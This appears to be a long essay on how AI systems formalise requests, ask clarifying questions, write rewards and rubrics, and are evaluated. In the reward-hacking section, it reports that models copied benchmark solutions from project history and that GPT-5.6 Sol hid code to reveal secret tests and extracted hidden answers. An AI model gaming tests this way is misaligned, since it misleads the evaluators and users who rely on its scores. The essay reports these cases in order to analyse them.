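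Planetarium, a benchmark from 2025, tests for such errors by checking whether an LLM's problem file is equivalent to a reference file. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs on 300 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.7% right, Gemma 4 31B 61.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 58.0% and Qwen3-Coder 30B 15.2%. Nearly all the incorrect files ran in a planner without an error.

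Two faults in Planetarium made the text contradict the reference file in 58 of the 300 sampled problems. All 58 were about robots painting floor tiles, and neither Claude model got any of them right. The same faults affect 3,086 problems in the full benchmark, exactly half of those about floor tiles. Sonnet 4.6 got 239 of the other 242 sampled problems right, so this task is nearly solved for a good LLM. But this is an easy version of the task, because the benchmark supplies the domain file and the LLM writes only the initial state and the goal.

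### Models of moving objects

In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs 20 undergraduate problems about motion to formalise in a less familiar language, one for systems such as robots and cars that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. In one problem, a point covers half a distance at speed v₀, then spends half the remaining time at speed v₁ and the other half at v₂. Its average speed is 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

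A formal model of this motion can easily have a loophole. Kabra and colleagues show a model in which every stage can last zero time, in which case the point doesn't move and any average speed fits. A parser wouldn't reject this model, because it checks only whether the model follows the language's rules. They found the loophole by calculating which average speeds the model allows and comparing the result with the textbook formula. The comparison also revealed that the formula relies on assumptions the textbook doesn't state, such as that the distance isn't zero.

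In the experiment, the LLMs could correct their syntax up to three times using messages from the parser. Counting the best of five attempts, o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. All three LLMs are now old. No LLM succeeded on the other six problems, but some of the models they wrote for those problems were too complex for the checking program, so they may have been correct.

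The check works only if the solution is already known, and an engineer with a new problem doesn't know it. But the engineer can run the machine and compare its movements with the model's predictions, which Kabra and colleagues see as an advantage over mathematics.

### Repair without a known answer

Vaccarino and colleagues found that when a model already runs, asking an LLM to review it for remaining errors often does harm. On logic problems, LLM reviewers objected to all the wrong formalisations but also to 90.6% of the correct ones, so an objection was very weak evidence of an error. Across five benchmarks in logic, constraint programming and planning, repairs based on such reviews broke 11.8% of the correct formalisations, and broke more formalisations than they fixed. On Planetarium, the repairs lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 9.4 points.

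The DRAGO system uses fixed checks to find errors in a formalisation and an LLM only to rewrite it. If a model is infeasible, DRAGO removes groups of constraints to find which ones conflict. In planning, it can prove that a goal is unreachable, or detect that the text mentions five blocks but the file declares four. It keeps a rewrite only if the new version runs and the same checks find fewer serious faults.

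DRAGO raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first attempt and broke only 1.3% of the formalisations that were already correct. Repairs that used only error messages from failed runs added 10.7 points in constraint programming, where many first attempts didn't run, but almost nothing in logic or planning. DRAGO still can't detect a missing requirement if the formalisation runs normally without it. For example, the tower formalisation with only "A is on B" as its goal would probably pass all of DRAGO's checks.

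To find a missing requirement, a system has to check the optimisation model against the original text. In OPT-Kraken, by Wu, Shen and colleagues, an LLM lists each requirement with the passage it comes from and checks whether the model includes it. The LLM also checks whether the text supports each part of the model. It doesn't see the solver's results while it searches for errors. In the workshop example, this comparison could reveal the missing limit on chairs even though the profit is right.

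Repairing GPT-5.6 Sol's models with OPT-Kraken raised its score on the six benchmarks from 51.2% to 65.7% without breaking any correct result. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to check and repair its own models raised the score only to 51.7%, because the repairs fixed 7.9% of the wrong results but broke 6.6% of the right ones. Reviewers compared 330 models that DeepSeek had written with the original problems, without knowing which versions OPT-Kraken had processed. They judged 9 faithful before repair and 171 afterwards, so nearly half were still unfaithful.

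## Completing a request that leaves things out

Comparing a model with the original text can't reveal a requirement that the text leaves out, and most real requests leave something out. For instance, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 doesn't settle whether the result should be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

A system can fill a gap in a request by assuming a default, inferring the answer from context, or asking. If the request is to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, the usual default is to keep one copy of each. Context can support or overrule that default. If the numbers identify customers for a mailing, the user presumably wants each customer to get one letter. If they are bids in an auction won by the lowest bid that only one person made, the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once. If the context fits both readings, the system has to guess or ask.

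### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, c the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and q the loss from asking a question. The average loss from guessing is p × c, so the system should ask when p × c is greater than q. If p is 30%, c is 10 and q is 1, the average loss is 3 from guessing and 1 from asking. With these values of c and q, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

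The rule assumes that the user answers correctly. If users misunderstand the question and answer wrongly one time in ten, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is still less than the 3 from guessing. If the system can reduce its chance of guessing wrong to 5% by reading the surrounding files, the expected loss from guessing falls to 0.5, and the system should proceed without asking.

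Gaps that are too small to ask about separately can be worth asking about together. If guessing causes a loss of 0.5 for each of ten gaps, the total loss is 5, so one message listing the assumptions is worthwhile if reading and correcting it causes the user a loss of less than 5.

To apply the rule, a system has to estimate all three numbers, and p is probably the hardest. An LLM that misses the second reading of "remove duplicates" in effect sets p to zero. The harm an error does depends on whether anyone will notice it. A user who sees the wrong list on the screen loses a minute, but a program that silently deletes customer records could do damage for months. A question causes little delay while the user is at the keyboard, but an agent that stops to ask at midnight may have to wait until morning. Lahiri lists the choice of what to clarify as an open problem, and wants systems to rank possible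 clarifications by how many bugs they would prevent.

### Asking with examples

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user about tests on which candidate programs disagree. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. An LLM writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger, so an even split scores highest. The user sees the highest-scoring test and says whether it is right. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and can repeat the process.

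Suppose the LLM writes ten programs for the duplicates request. Four remove every number that appears more than once, five keep the first copy of each number, and one keeps one copy of each number and sorts the list.

| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

TiCoder would ask about the last test, because either answer eliminates at least four programs. The split also gives a rough estimate of p, since four of the ten programs follow a different reading from the rest. But if all ten programs kept one copy of each number, no test could separate the two readings, and TiCoder could not detect the other one.

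Fakhoury and colleagues first tried the method without people, using each problem's reference solution to answer the questions. On 427 short Python problems, a version of GPT-4 got 67.1% right with its first program. One yes-or-no answer raised this to 81.6%, and five answers raised it to 83.7%, so most of the benefit came from the first question. Putting all the benchmark's own tests into the request raised the score to 80.9%, about the same as one well-chosen question.

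They then tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. In each of three short Python tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five or say that there was none. In one task, they saw only the five programs. In another, they first approved or rejected two tests, and the system removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. In the remaining task, they saw only the tests' inputs and had to supply the outputs. Participants judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% when they approved or rejected tests, and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the rise to 84% was statistically significant.

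Each percentage rests on only about 15 attempts, and the conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers selected tests that would each catch at least one faulty program, and always included a correct program. They also fixed the wording of each request and answered questions about what it meant. The study is therefore decent evidence that tests help people recognise a program that does what they already want, but it doesn't show that tests help them decide what they want.

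Users also make mistakes, and a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have objected if the system had suggested 3.

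### Noticing what is missing

With TiCoder, an ordinary program picks the question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether LLMs can pick it themselves when a problem is unambiguous but lacks a fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we need to know how many she started with to work out how many she has left. Each problem lacks at most one necessary fact, and the LLM chooses a question from a list. In the planning problems, it can also answer that no question is needed. A robot that has to put block A on block B must know whether something is on top of A, but it can ignore blocks that are not in the way.

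The best LLMs chose the right question for over 90% of school mathematics problems but for at most about half of the logic and planning problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, scored 91% on mathematics word problems, 50% on logic and 42% on planning. These systems date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are probably a poor guide to current ones.

Knowing how to solve a problem was not enough to identify what was missing from it. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the problems that GPT-4o could solve once they were complete, its score for choosing the right question rose from 24% to 33% in planning and stayed at 27% in logic. The logic result is weaker evidence because an LLM could have solved the complete problems by guessing. Each solution was either "true" or "false", and a problem counted if the LLM solved any one of its several complete versions.

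A simple search program did far better than any of the LLMs. Searching up to ten steps deep, it found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. Once a problem is formal, finding the missing fact is itself a formal task that a conventional program can do. But a client's request for software doesn't come with a list of variables for such a program to search.

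Standard tests of coding agents reveal little about this ability because they supply clear requirements. *SpecBench* (2026) cites the example of SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers added requirements to remove ambiguity. Ambig-SWE instead gives an agent a deliberately incomplete report of a software fault and lets the agent question a simulated user who wrote it. Beyond programming, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs did better when given more context for the tasks in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations.

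*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, an LLM that has the full requirements. When the agent decides it knows enough, it builds the software without further contact, and the result must pass every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine LLMs, with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%. For two weaker LLMs, the researchers also measured success without any questions and with the full requirements from the start.

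| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking, compared with 25 when it was given the full requirements, so about half of its failures came from things it had not found out or had not understood. A separate check suggests that misunderstanding played a part, because the nine LLMs later gave wrong answers to 3% to 6% of questions about requirements the client had fully explained.

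The very low scores without questions probably exaggerate how much a real client would gain from being asked. The acceptance tests depend on details such as how to start the program and what form its output takes, which an agent could hardly guess and a client might not care about. Li, Wang and colleagues also told the agents to clarify the request and let them ask any number of questions, so q in the rule for asking was practically zero. Their results show how well agents ask when they are told to and questions carry no penalty, but not whether they would ask on their own.

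### What coding agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An LLM read the transcripts and listed the important decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, how to approach it and what counts as done, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude made the rest, including nearly a third of the planning decisions. Users were presumably glad to leave some of these open.

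When the LLM rated a user as a novice at the task, the session ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Better requests may explain part of this gap, because the rating took into account how precisely users gave directions.

An earlier Anthropic study found that Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post about Anthropic's figures by the software company Cosmic. Of the times Claude stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request, according to *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a post about the study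 by the company Darwin AI. If those shares also hold for the most complex goals, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns and to offer a choice in about 6%.

These figures count only the questions Claude asked, so they can't show how often it should have asked but silently assumed something instead. People's most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. This gives only a hint of how often Claude did so, because people can only correct assumptions they notice.

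### Wants that appear late

Asking the user for missing details works only if the user can supply them. Brooks argued, and the Yamanashi team found, that people often can't until they have seen a result. If this is typical, even a system that asks perfect questions at the start will miss part of what its users want.

Li, Wang and colleagues looked at when requirements missing from the first request came up in the real conversations between clients and freelancers on the Upwork jobs. On average, 69% came up in the first quarter of the period the messages covered. Clients may have had some of the later ones in mind all along. Some of the early ones may have come from seeing a first draft, since the timing of the messages doesn't show when the work began.

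When a client had changed a requirement, the researchers gave the simulated client the final version. This makes the test easier than the original job in one important way, because an agent can learn on the first day what the real client may have decided only weeks later.

Fast prototypes seem to be the natural solution. A coding agent can often build a rough version in minutes, and if the user will spot a wrong reading immediately, the loss from an error might fall from 10 to 2. With a 30% chance of error, guessing then has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent should build something and show it. It could also build both versions of the duplicates program and let the user compare the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4.

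Concrete examples seem to help people put their thoughts into words. In the TiCoder study, participants who saw no tests struggled to explain what confused them about a task until they came up with an example. One asked whether the numbers to multiply had to be next to each other, and could state the question clearly only by working through the list 1, 2, 4, 1.

But showing people more results is not enough. The participants who saw five finished programs and no tests chose correctly only 40% of the time. A prototype reveals a misunderstanding only on a case where the possible readings differ, and someone who tries the duplicates program on 1, 2, 3 will see the same result from either version. The system therefore needs to choose cases for its prototypes as carefully as TiCoder chooses tests. For the ward, it could draw up one rota for each meaning of "fair" and show the nurses a month in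 which all three differ.

Faster programming also doesn't speed up the experience that people learn from. An LLM could have made each of the Yamanashi team's revisions in minutes, but the head nurses would still have needed time to review the rotas. Some problems may become clear only after the nurses have worked a rota, and the hospital can't undo a month of bad nights. A simulation could help with problems that someone has already thought of, such as too little rest between shifts. It can't show that B finds two nights in a row harder than two nights a week apart if nobody, including B, has noticed this.

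## Deciding what counts as success

Some gaps in a request concern facts, such as how many nights the ward has to cover or whether A will be on leave. If a model gets one of these wrong, anyone can prove it by checking the calendar. The success test, however, ranks outcomes, and people who agree about every fact can still rank outcomes differently. Everybody on the ward may accept that a night causes 1 unit of hardship for A and 3 for B, and some will still prefer that each work two nights.

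Values also influence which problem the ward picks and which facts it puts in the model. But once the variables and constraints are fixed, the choice of test alone determines whether the solver gives A four, three or two nights. This choice matters less in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, than in some other fields. A program should return the right outputs, but someone must also decide how slow it may be and whether a crash once a year is acceptable.

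### Judgement as the setting of payoffs

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate facts from values with the usual model of a decision. A person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction s gives a probability for each possible state, and a payoff function u(x, θ) gives the value of each action in each state. The best action has the highest average payoff, Σ P(θ|s) · u(x, θ). Textbooks usually take u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how people work it out, and call that process judgement.

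Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Unless the bank is sure whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank 90 and refusing a legitimate one costs 10, because it annoys a customer. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If annoying a customer costs 30 instead, the threshold rises to 25%. So if a machine predicts a 15% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second.

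Agrawal and colleagues argue that judgement generally becomes more valuable as prediction becomes cheaper, because a prediction lets people act differently in different situations. Suppose an office receives ten equally common kinds of request. Standard treatment is worth 5 for every kind. Special treatment is worth 10 for some kinds and 0 for others, and until someone studies a kind, there is a 40% chance that special treatment is worth 10 for it. Special treatment is therefore worth 4 on average, so the office gives every request standard treatment.

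Now the staff study one kind of request and find that special treatment is worth 10 for it. If nobody can recognise these requests when they arrive, the discovery is useless, because giving everyone special treatment would still be worth only 4.6 on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4). If a machine can recognise them, the office gains 5 each time one arrives. Each further kind the machine learns to recognise gives the staff a reason to work out another payoff.

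This doesn't hold for every sort of judgement. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish between spotting hidden benefits and hidden costs of a risky action. Without a good prediction, a cautious person takes the safe action, and only learning of a hidden benefit would change that. Better prediction leads the same person to take the risky action more often, which makes spotting costs more valuable and spotting benefits less valuable. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they conclude that better tools always increase the value of being able to notice that something could be improved, and usually, but not always, increase the value of being able to tell which action suits a situation. All of these results come from economic models, which don't establish how large the effects are in real offices.

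### When a machine can take over judgement

According to the 2019 paper, a task can be automated when someone can put the judgement into the machine's instructions in advance. On this account, driverless vehicles became possible because it is fairly easy to say what a car should do in each situation once the car can predict the situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and the rarest ones, where nobody knows a better action than a standard default, while people handle those in between.

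A machine can also learn judgement from examples. Each time a person overrules its recommendation because of a hidden drawback, the machine gets another example of when such drawbacks occur. According to the 2018 paper, prediction can replace judgement once there are enough of these examples. If the head nurse corrects every rota by hand, a system could learn which rotas she will reject and stop proposing them.

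Agrawal and colleagues name several obstacles to machines learning human judgement. Workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Some decisions come up too rarely to provide enough examples, and people may refuse to share the necessary information. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb agrees that a machine with enough data could in principle predict judgement, but adds that people's tastes change and that nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. The economist Kevin Bryan, on the same podcast, calls judgement a sliding scale. He says a machine that watched his face in light and heavy rain could learn how much he dislikes rain and then decide for him when to take an umbrella.

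The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge, because no AI system at the time could work out a payoff function that exists in people's heads. That was reasonable then, but an LLM can now suggest plausible payoffs for the bank in seconds, because its training data includes a great deal about what annoys customers. Goldfarb says in the interview that he didn't anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The theory is still right about what information a machine needs, but it is a poor guide to how long only people will be able to supply it. The earlier doubts about inferring aims from behaviour, and about who is entitled to decide, also remain.

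People may also give up the decision without meaning to. The 2018 paper shows that someone with limited attention does best to leave some decisions entirely to a machine, even ones their own judgement would improve, because watching everything would make them worse at the decisions that matter most. Goldfarb argues that an organisation choosing an AI vendor delegates to it much of the decision about what matters, so he advises managers to work out which outcomes they want before they talk to any vendor.

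### Rewards written by a machine

AI systems already write limited tests of success. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function to score its attempts, and writing a good one by hand is slow. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which an LLM writes the reward function as code.

1. A person supplies a description of the task in words, the code of the simulated environment, and a fitness function F, which measures how well a trained robot does the task.
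2. The LLM writes several candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate, a simulated robot trains on that reward, and F scores the result.
4. The system adds the best candidate and a report on its results to the LLM's prompt.
5. The LLM writes a new set of candidates, and the cycle repeats a fixed number of times. The system keeps the reward function with the highest score from any round.

A robot may need another reward to learn from even when a person has already supplied F. Suppose a robot hand has to open a door, and F is 1 if the door ends up open and 0 if it doesn't. A hand that moves at random almost never opens a door, so it would get 0 nearly every time and learn nothing. A useful reward gives partial credit, for example for moving closer to the handle and for turning it. But if closeness earns too much, the robot will wait beside the handle. The report would then show a high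 reward for closeness and a fitness of 0, and the LLM could make closeness count for less in the next draft.

The repetition matters because first drafts often fail. According to *Eureka*, the code may not run, and even if it does, the robot may do the task badly. With GPT-4 writing the code, the final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

People supplied F, the measure used to pick the winner in every one of those comparisons. The LLM was better than the experts at turning a definition of success into something a robot could learn from, which is part of formalisation, but it didn't choose the definition. It was hard to write a formula for making a simulated humanoid run naturally, so the researchers had people describe in words what was wrong with its movements. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the LLM choose how to vary the simulated conditions,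 such as friction, so that the training would carry over to real machines. A real four-legged robot trained this way could balance on a yoga ball. People again chose the task, and they could see at a glance whether the robot had fallen off.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

No short formula can distinguish good medical advice from bad. A common solution is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A second LLM, the grader, reads an answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points.

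Suppose someone writes that their father has chest pain and is sweating. A rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance at once, 4 for saying what to do until it arrives, and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that only says to call an ambulance, but in technical language, gets 10 points. A clear answer that explains what to do but omits calling an ambulance gets 6. If the advice to call an ambulance were worth only 4 points, the second answer would score higher, 6 to 4. Whoever writes the rubric sets these points, which are payoffs in Agrawal and colleagues' sense.

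The grader's part of the work is now fairly reliable. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for medical conversations. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on whether answers met these criteria about as well as doctors agreed with one another. In OpenAI's GDPval, an automatic grader comparing two pieces of professional work agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An LLM that comes within five points of an expert is useful, though experts themselves often disagree about which piece is better. OpenAI still relies on trained human reviewers for GDPval's main results and describes their grading as costly but increasingly necessary. The LLM judges that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026 agreed with human reviewers more often, but they were judging whether Lean translations were faithful to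 a text, which depends much less on values.

Writing the rubric is harder to automate than applying it. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, had LLMs write a rubric for each question and used the rubrics to train another LLM. On medical questions, this worked up to roughly 30% better than training on a single overall grade. But the LLMs that wrote the rubrics could usually see an expert's answer, and rubrics written without one were less useful. As with Eureka, the LLMs turned a human example of success into a test that a computer could apply thousands of times. Anything the expert forgot, such as the ambulance, might well be missing from the rubric too.

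### When the test becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school's exam results may be a good measure of its teaching until its funding depends on them. Then the school can raise its results by teaching better, but also by drilling pupils on past papers or discouraging weak ones from sitting the exam.

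In AI, the corresponding problem is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The robot waiting by the door handle is a mild case. A more serious one occurred in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests coding agents on changes to real software projects. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

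Reward hacking requires a test that is incomplete in the sense used earlier, meaning that it accepts something it should reject. An incomplete test can work well for years with a weak solver and fail with a strong one. Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits a bug in the test by chance and scores higher than any legitimate attempt. A solver that makes ten attempts and keeps the best will select an exploit about 1% of the time. With a thousand attempts this rises to 63%, and with five thousand to over 99%. A system that has learned to look for such bugs needs far fewer attempts.

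This is a problem for anyone who hopes that people can keep writing the tests while machines get better at passing them, because better solvers need more carefully written tests. A head nurse who draws up one rota and adjusts it until it looks sensible can work with a rough definition of "fair". But a solver that searches through billions of rotas will find the ones that score highest under that definition, even if they are also the ones furthest from what the ward wants.

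### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the measure uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

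METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts.

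| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, which Transformer converts to nearly seven working weeks, is at least 24 times the lowest. All three figures come from the same model and the same recorded attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one long task, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in two and cheating in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is too long for the model under the first rule, but not under the other two.

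Someone who wants to use the model for honest work cares about the score under the first rule. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might care more about the last, although finding an answer in a badly protected file doesn't show that a system could have done weeks of work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, when it may have cheated because it was stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The usual rule can underestimate the model, since a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it properly.

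METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Some apparent cheating may therefore result from instructions that didn't make clear enough what was forbidden, just as a user's request for software can leave requirements unclear.

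### How often people's own tests are wrong

It is fairer to compare a machine's success tests with those that experts write than with perfect ones. Recent audits of well-known benchmarks give some idea of how good experts' tests are.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from real software projects. An AI system reads a description of a bug and changes the program, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. To build the set, OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and discard the unsuitable ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

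The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that were unsound, in the sense used earlier, because they required particular details and so rejected correct solutions. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that were unsound because they checked features that the description left out. For example, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in one function, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

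The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that models often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems are so badly broken that no system can pass them. They would make up 18% of the failures of a system that solves half of the sound problems, and 69% of the failures of one that solves 95% of them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so if the 362 unaudited problems had no faults, the rate for the full set would be about 16%. This minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

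OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. A lower estimate is unsurprising, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

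The best result on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best system must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Leniency probably explains this. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, and others may be solvable from memory. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered the required name from the software's release notes.

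Mathematics has fared no better, even in FrontierMath, whose problems were written specially for testing AI. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI put known uncorrected errors at only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after people had checked the problems, the June update dealt with errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, out of what must have been 350.

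So experts who try to write exact tests, and have colleagues review them, can still get a third or more wrong when the problems are hard. The best LLM's 22% error rate on software specifications for contest problems looks less bad by that standard, though the two rates are not directly comparable. Contest problems are simpler, and the programmers who wrote the tests in both coding benchmarks wanted to check one particular change, not define success for anyone who might attempt the task. Nobody seems to have given experts and current LLMs the same requests and had the requesters judge the resulting tests without knowing who wrote which.

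The audits do directly compare engineers and AI agents at checking tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the agents' diagnosis in 74% of cases, but found more faults than the agents did, especially tests that were too lenient (9.4% of the benchmark against 4.1%). In FrontierMath, however, a review with AI led to the discovery of far more errors than Epoch AI had suspected. Machines that are somewhat worse than a careful expert at examining one test can still find faults that experts missed, because they can examine every test in a large set without getting tired.

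The reviewers shared a standard for judging all these faults. They could agree that a test shouldn't demand a name the task never mentioned, or that a recorded answer was wrong. A ward that has chosen the wrong meaning of "fair" has no answer key to check its choice against, so the audits probably understate how often people's success tests fail to match what they want.

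## Finding problems worth posing

An LLM can list, in seconds, dozens of questions that the hospital ward could have asked instead of how to share out four night shifts. Kasparov's claim that machines can't think up new directions is therefore doubtful if it is about producing ideas. It is much harder to judge which questions are worth anyone's time.

Suppose a program starts with ten mathematical concepts and makes new ones by combining every pair, in either order, and each concept with itself. After one round it has 110 concepts, after two rounds 12,110, and after three about 147 million, nearly all of them worthless. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains that such programs therefore use rules of thumb to choose which combinations to explore.

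Going through candidates one by one can still produce discoveries if someone knows what to look for. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes his search in 2000 for the simplest axiom system for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The simplest one known used nine operations. He had a computer go through the possibilities and found a single axiom with only six, which he could never have constructed himself. Wolfram had supplied both the question and the measure of simplicity.

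### Where questions come from

*Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, revisits an early twentieth-century debate about the foundations of mathematics. David Hilbert had shown how to derive geometry from axioms without relying on what words such as "point" and "line" mean. Henri Poincaré appreciated the achievement, but noted that Hilbert took his axioms as given without considering their psychological origin.

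Edward Huntington, who devised axiom systems himself, gave an example in 1937. Write ab for "a and b", and a′ for "not a". We can then define a ∨ b, or "a or b", as (a′b′)′, which means that a and b are not both false. It follows from the axioms that a(b ∨ c) equals ab ∨ ac, but not that anyone should ask what a(b ∨ c) equals, or that (a′b′)′ deserves a name. Huntington thought the question came from "the realm of human volition".

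The same kind of result can be fascinating for one purpose and useless for another. William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that one equation is enough to define a group, a basic structure in algebra that mathematicians usually define with several axioms. Venkatesh could never use this definition in his course because he finds the machine's proof nearly impossible to follow. Wolfram was delighted by a very similar result about logic because he wanted to know how simple an axiom could be, not how to teach the subject.

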